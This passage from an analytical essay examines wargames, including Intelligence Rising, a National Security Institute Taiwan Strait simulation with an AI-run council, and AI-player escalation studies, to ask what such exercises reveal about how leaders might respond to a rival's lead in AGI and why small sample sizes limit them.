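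Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, some of which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

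The model by Abraham and colleagues weighs the same two quantities, the gain from winning and the shared harm from going too fast. The exercise suggests that people who advise governments would weigh them in roughly the way the model assumes. It also shows how little information they might have. Players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they disagreed about what "AGI" meant and therefore about how much time they had. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead would last.

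But the exercise can't show that belief in a lasting advantage caused the aggressive advice. Players who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to believe in the advantage and to recommend tough measures. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups different intelligence about how long the lead would last. All the players were also on the American side, so the exercise shows more about when advisers might want to act than about how a confrontation would unfold.

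In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the development of advanced AI, players run governments and technology companies, and rivals have a chance to respond. Katzke and Futerman cite a report on the game, which found that runners-up regularly go to war directly. According to that report, a state that is behind will probably feel "justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty protects its independence once the leader deploys its AI. This is the commitment problem, and it suggests that a treaty made beforehand might make such states less inclined to attack. Players often reach international agreements in the game but find them hard to keep.

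Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". This fits the worry that a promise of restraint may not survive a change of government. It also means the designers' and players' assumptions about American politics can strongly affect how a session ends.

Another exercise, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), compared a human American security council with one run by AI. The human council decided not to defend two small islands by force, but it planned to escort ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The AI council was more cautious. The Chinese team eventually chose to invade Taiwan, which the report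 attributes to both the humans' aggressive moves and the AI's caution.

### From players to presidents

Americans also played the Chinese side in that exercise, and the National Security Institute warns that they may have assumed Chinese leaders would reason as Americans do. This problem is especially serious for studying preventive war, because the result depends on what each side believes about the other's fears. Americans playing Chinese leaders might see a threat that Beijing would miss in an American breakthrough, or trust an assurance that Beijing would ignore.

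Players also know that their mistakes won't kill anyone. That could make them more reckless than real leaders, though some may be more careful because colleagues are watching. Players also know from the start that AGI matters, because the scenario is about it. Real leaders might dismiss an intelligence report that players would take seriously, which is one of the main reasons to expect real leaders to hold back.

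The small number of sessions also limits what these exercises can show. Suppose all six runs of an exercise ended without anyone recommending an attack. Even if players had a 39% chance of recommending one in each run, six peaceful runs in a row would still happen about once in twenty times. Researchers would need 59 peaceful runs in a row to rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence. A game of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, so 59 games would take up to nearly 300 hours. A shorter version takes about three hours, and the creators have found that players of the online version tend to lose interest.

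For this reason, exercises are better for learning how people reach a decision than how often they would make it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in the reasoning players explain in a discussion afterwards. A session could show, for instance, that players ignored a warning because they distrusted its source, or that being part of a team made them more aggressive. Designers can then look for the same weakness in a real government's procedures.

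AI players could make it practical to run a wargame hundreds of times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. They think researchers still don't know what makes AI players escalate. War on the Rocks has also published a proposal to design such games as controlled experiments and calibrate the AI players. Until researchers have done that, a thousand runs could estimate very precisely how often a particular AI model attacks, but still provide little evidence of what a president would do.
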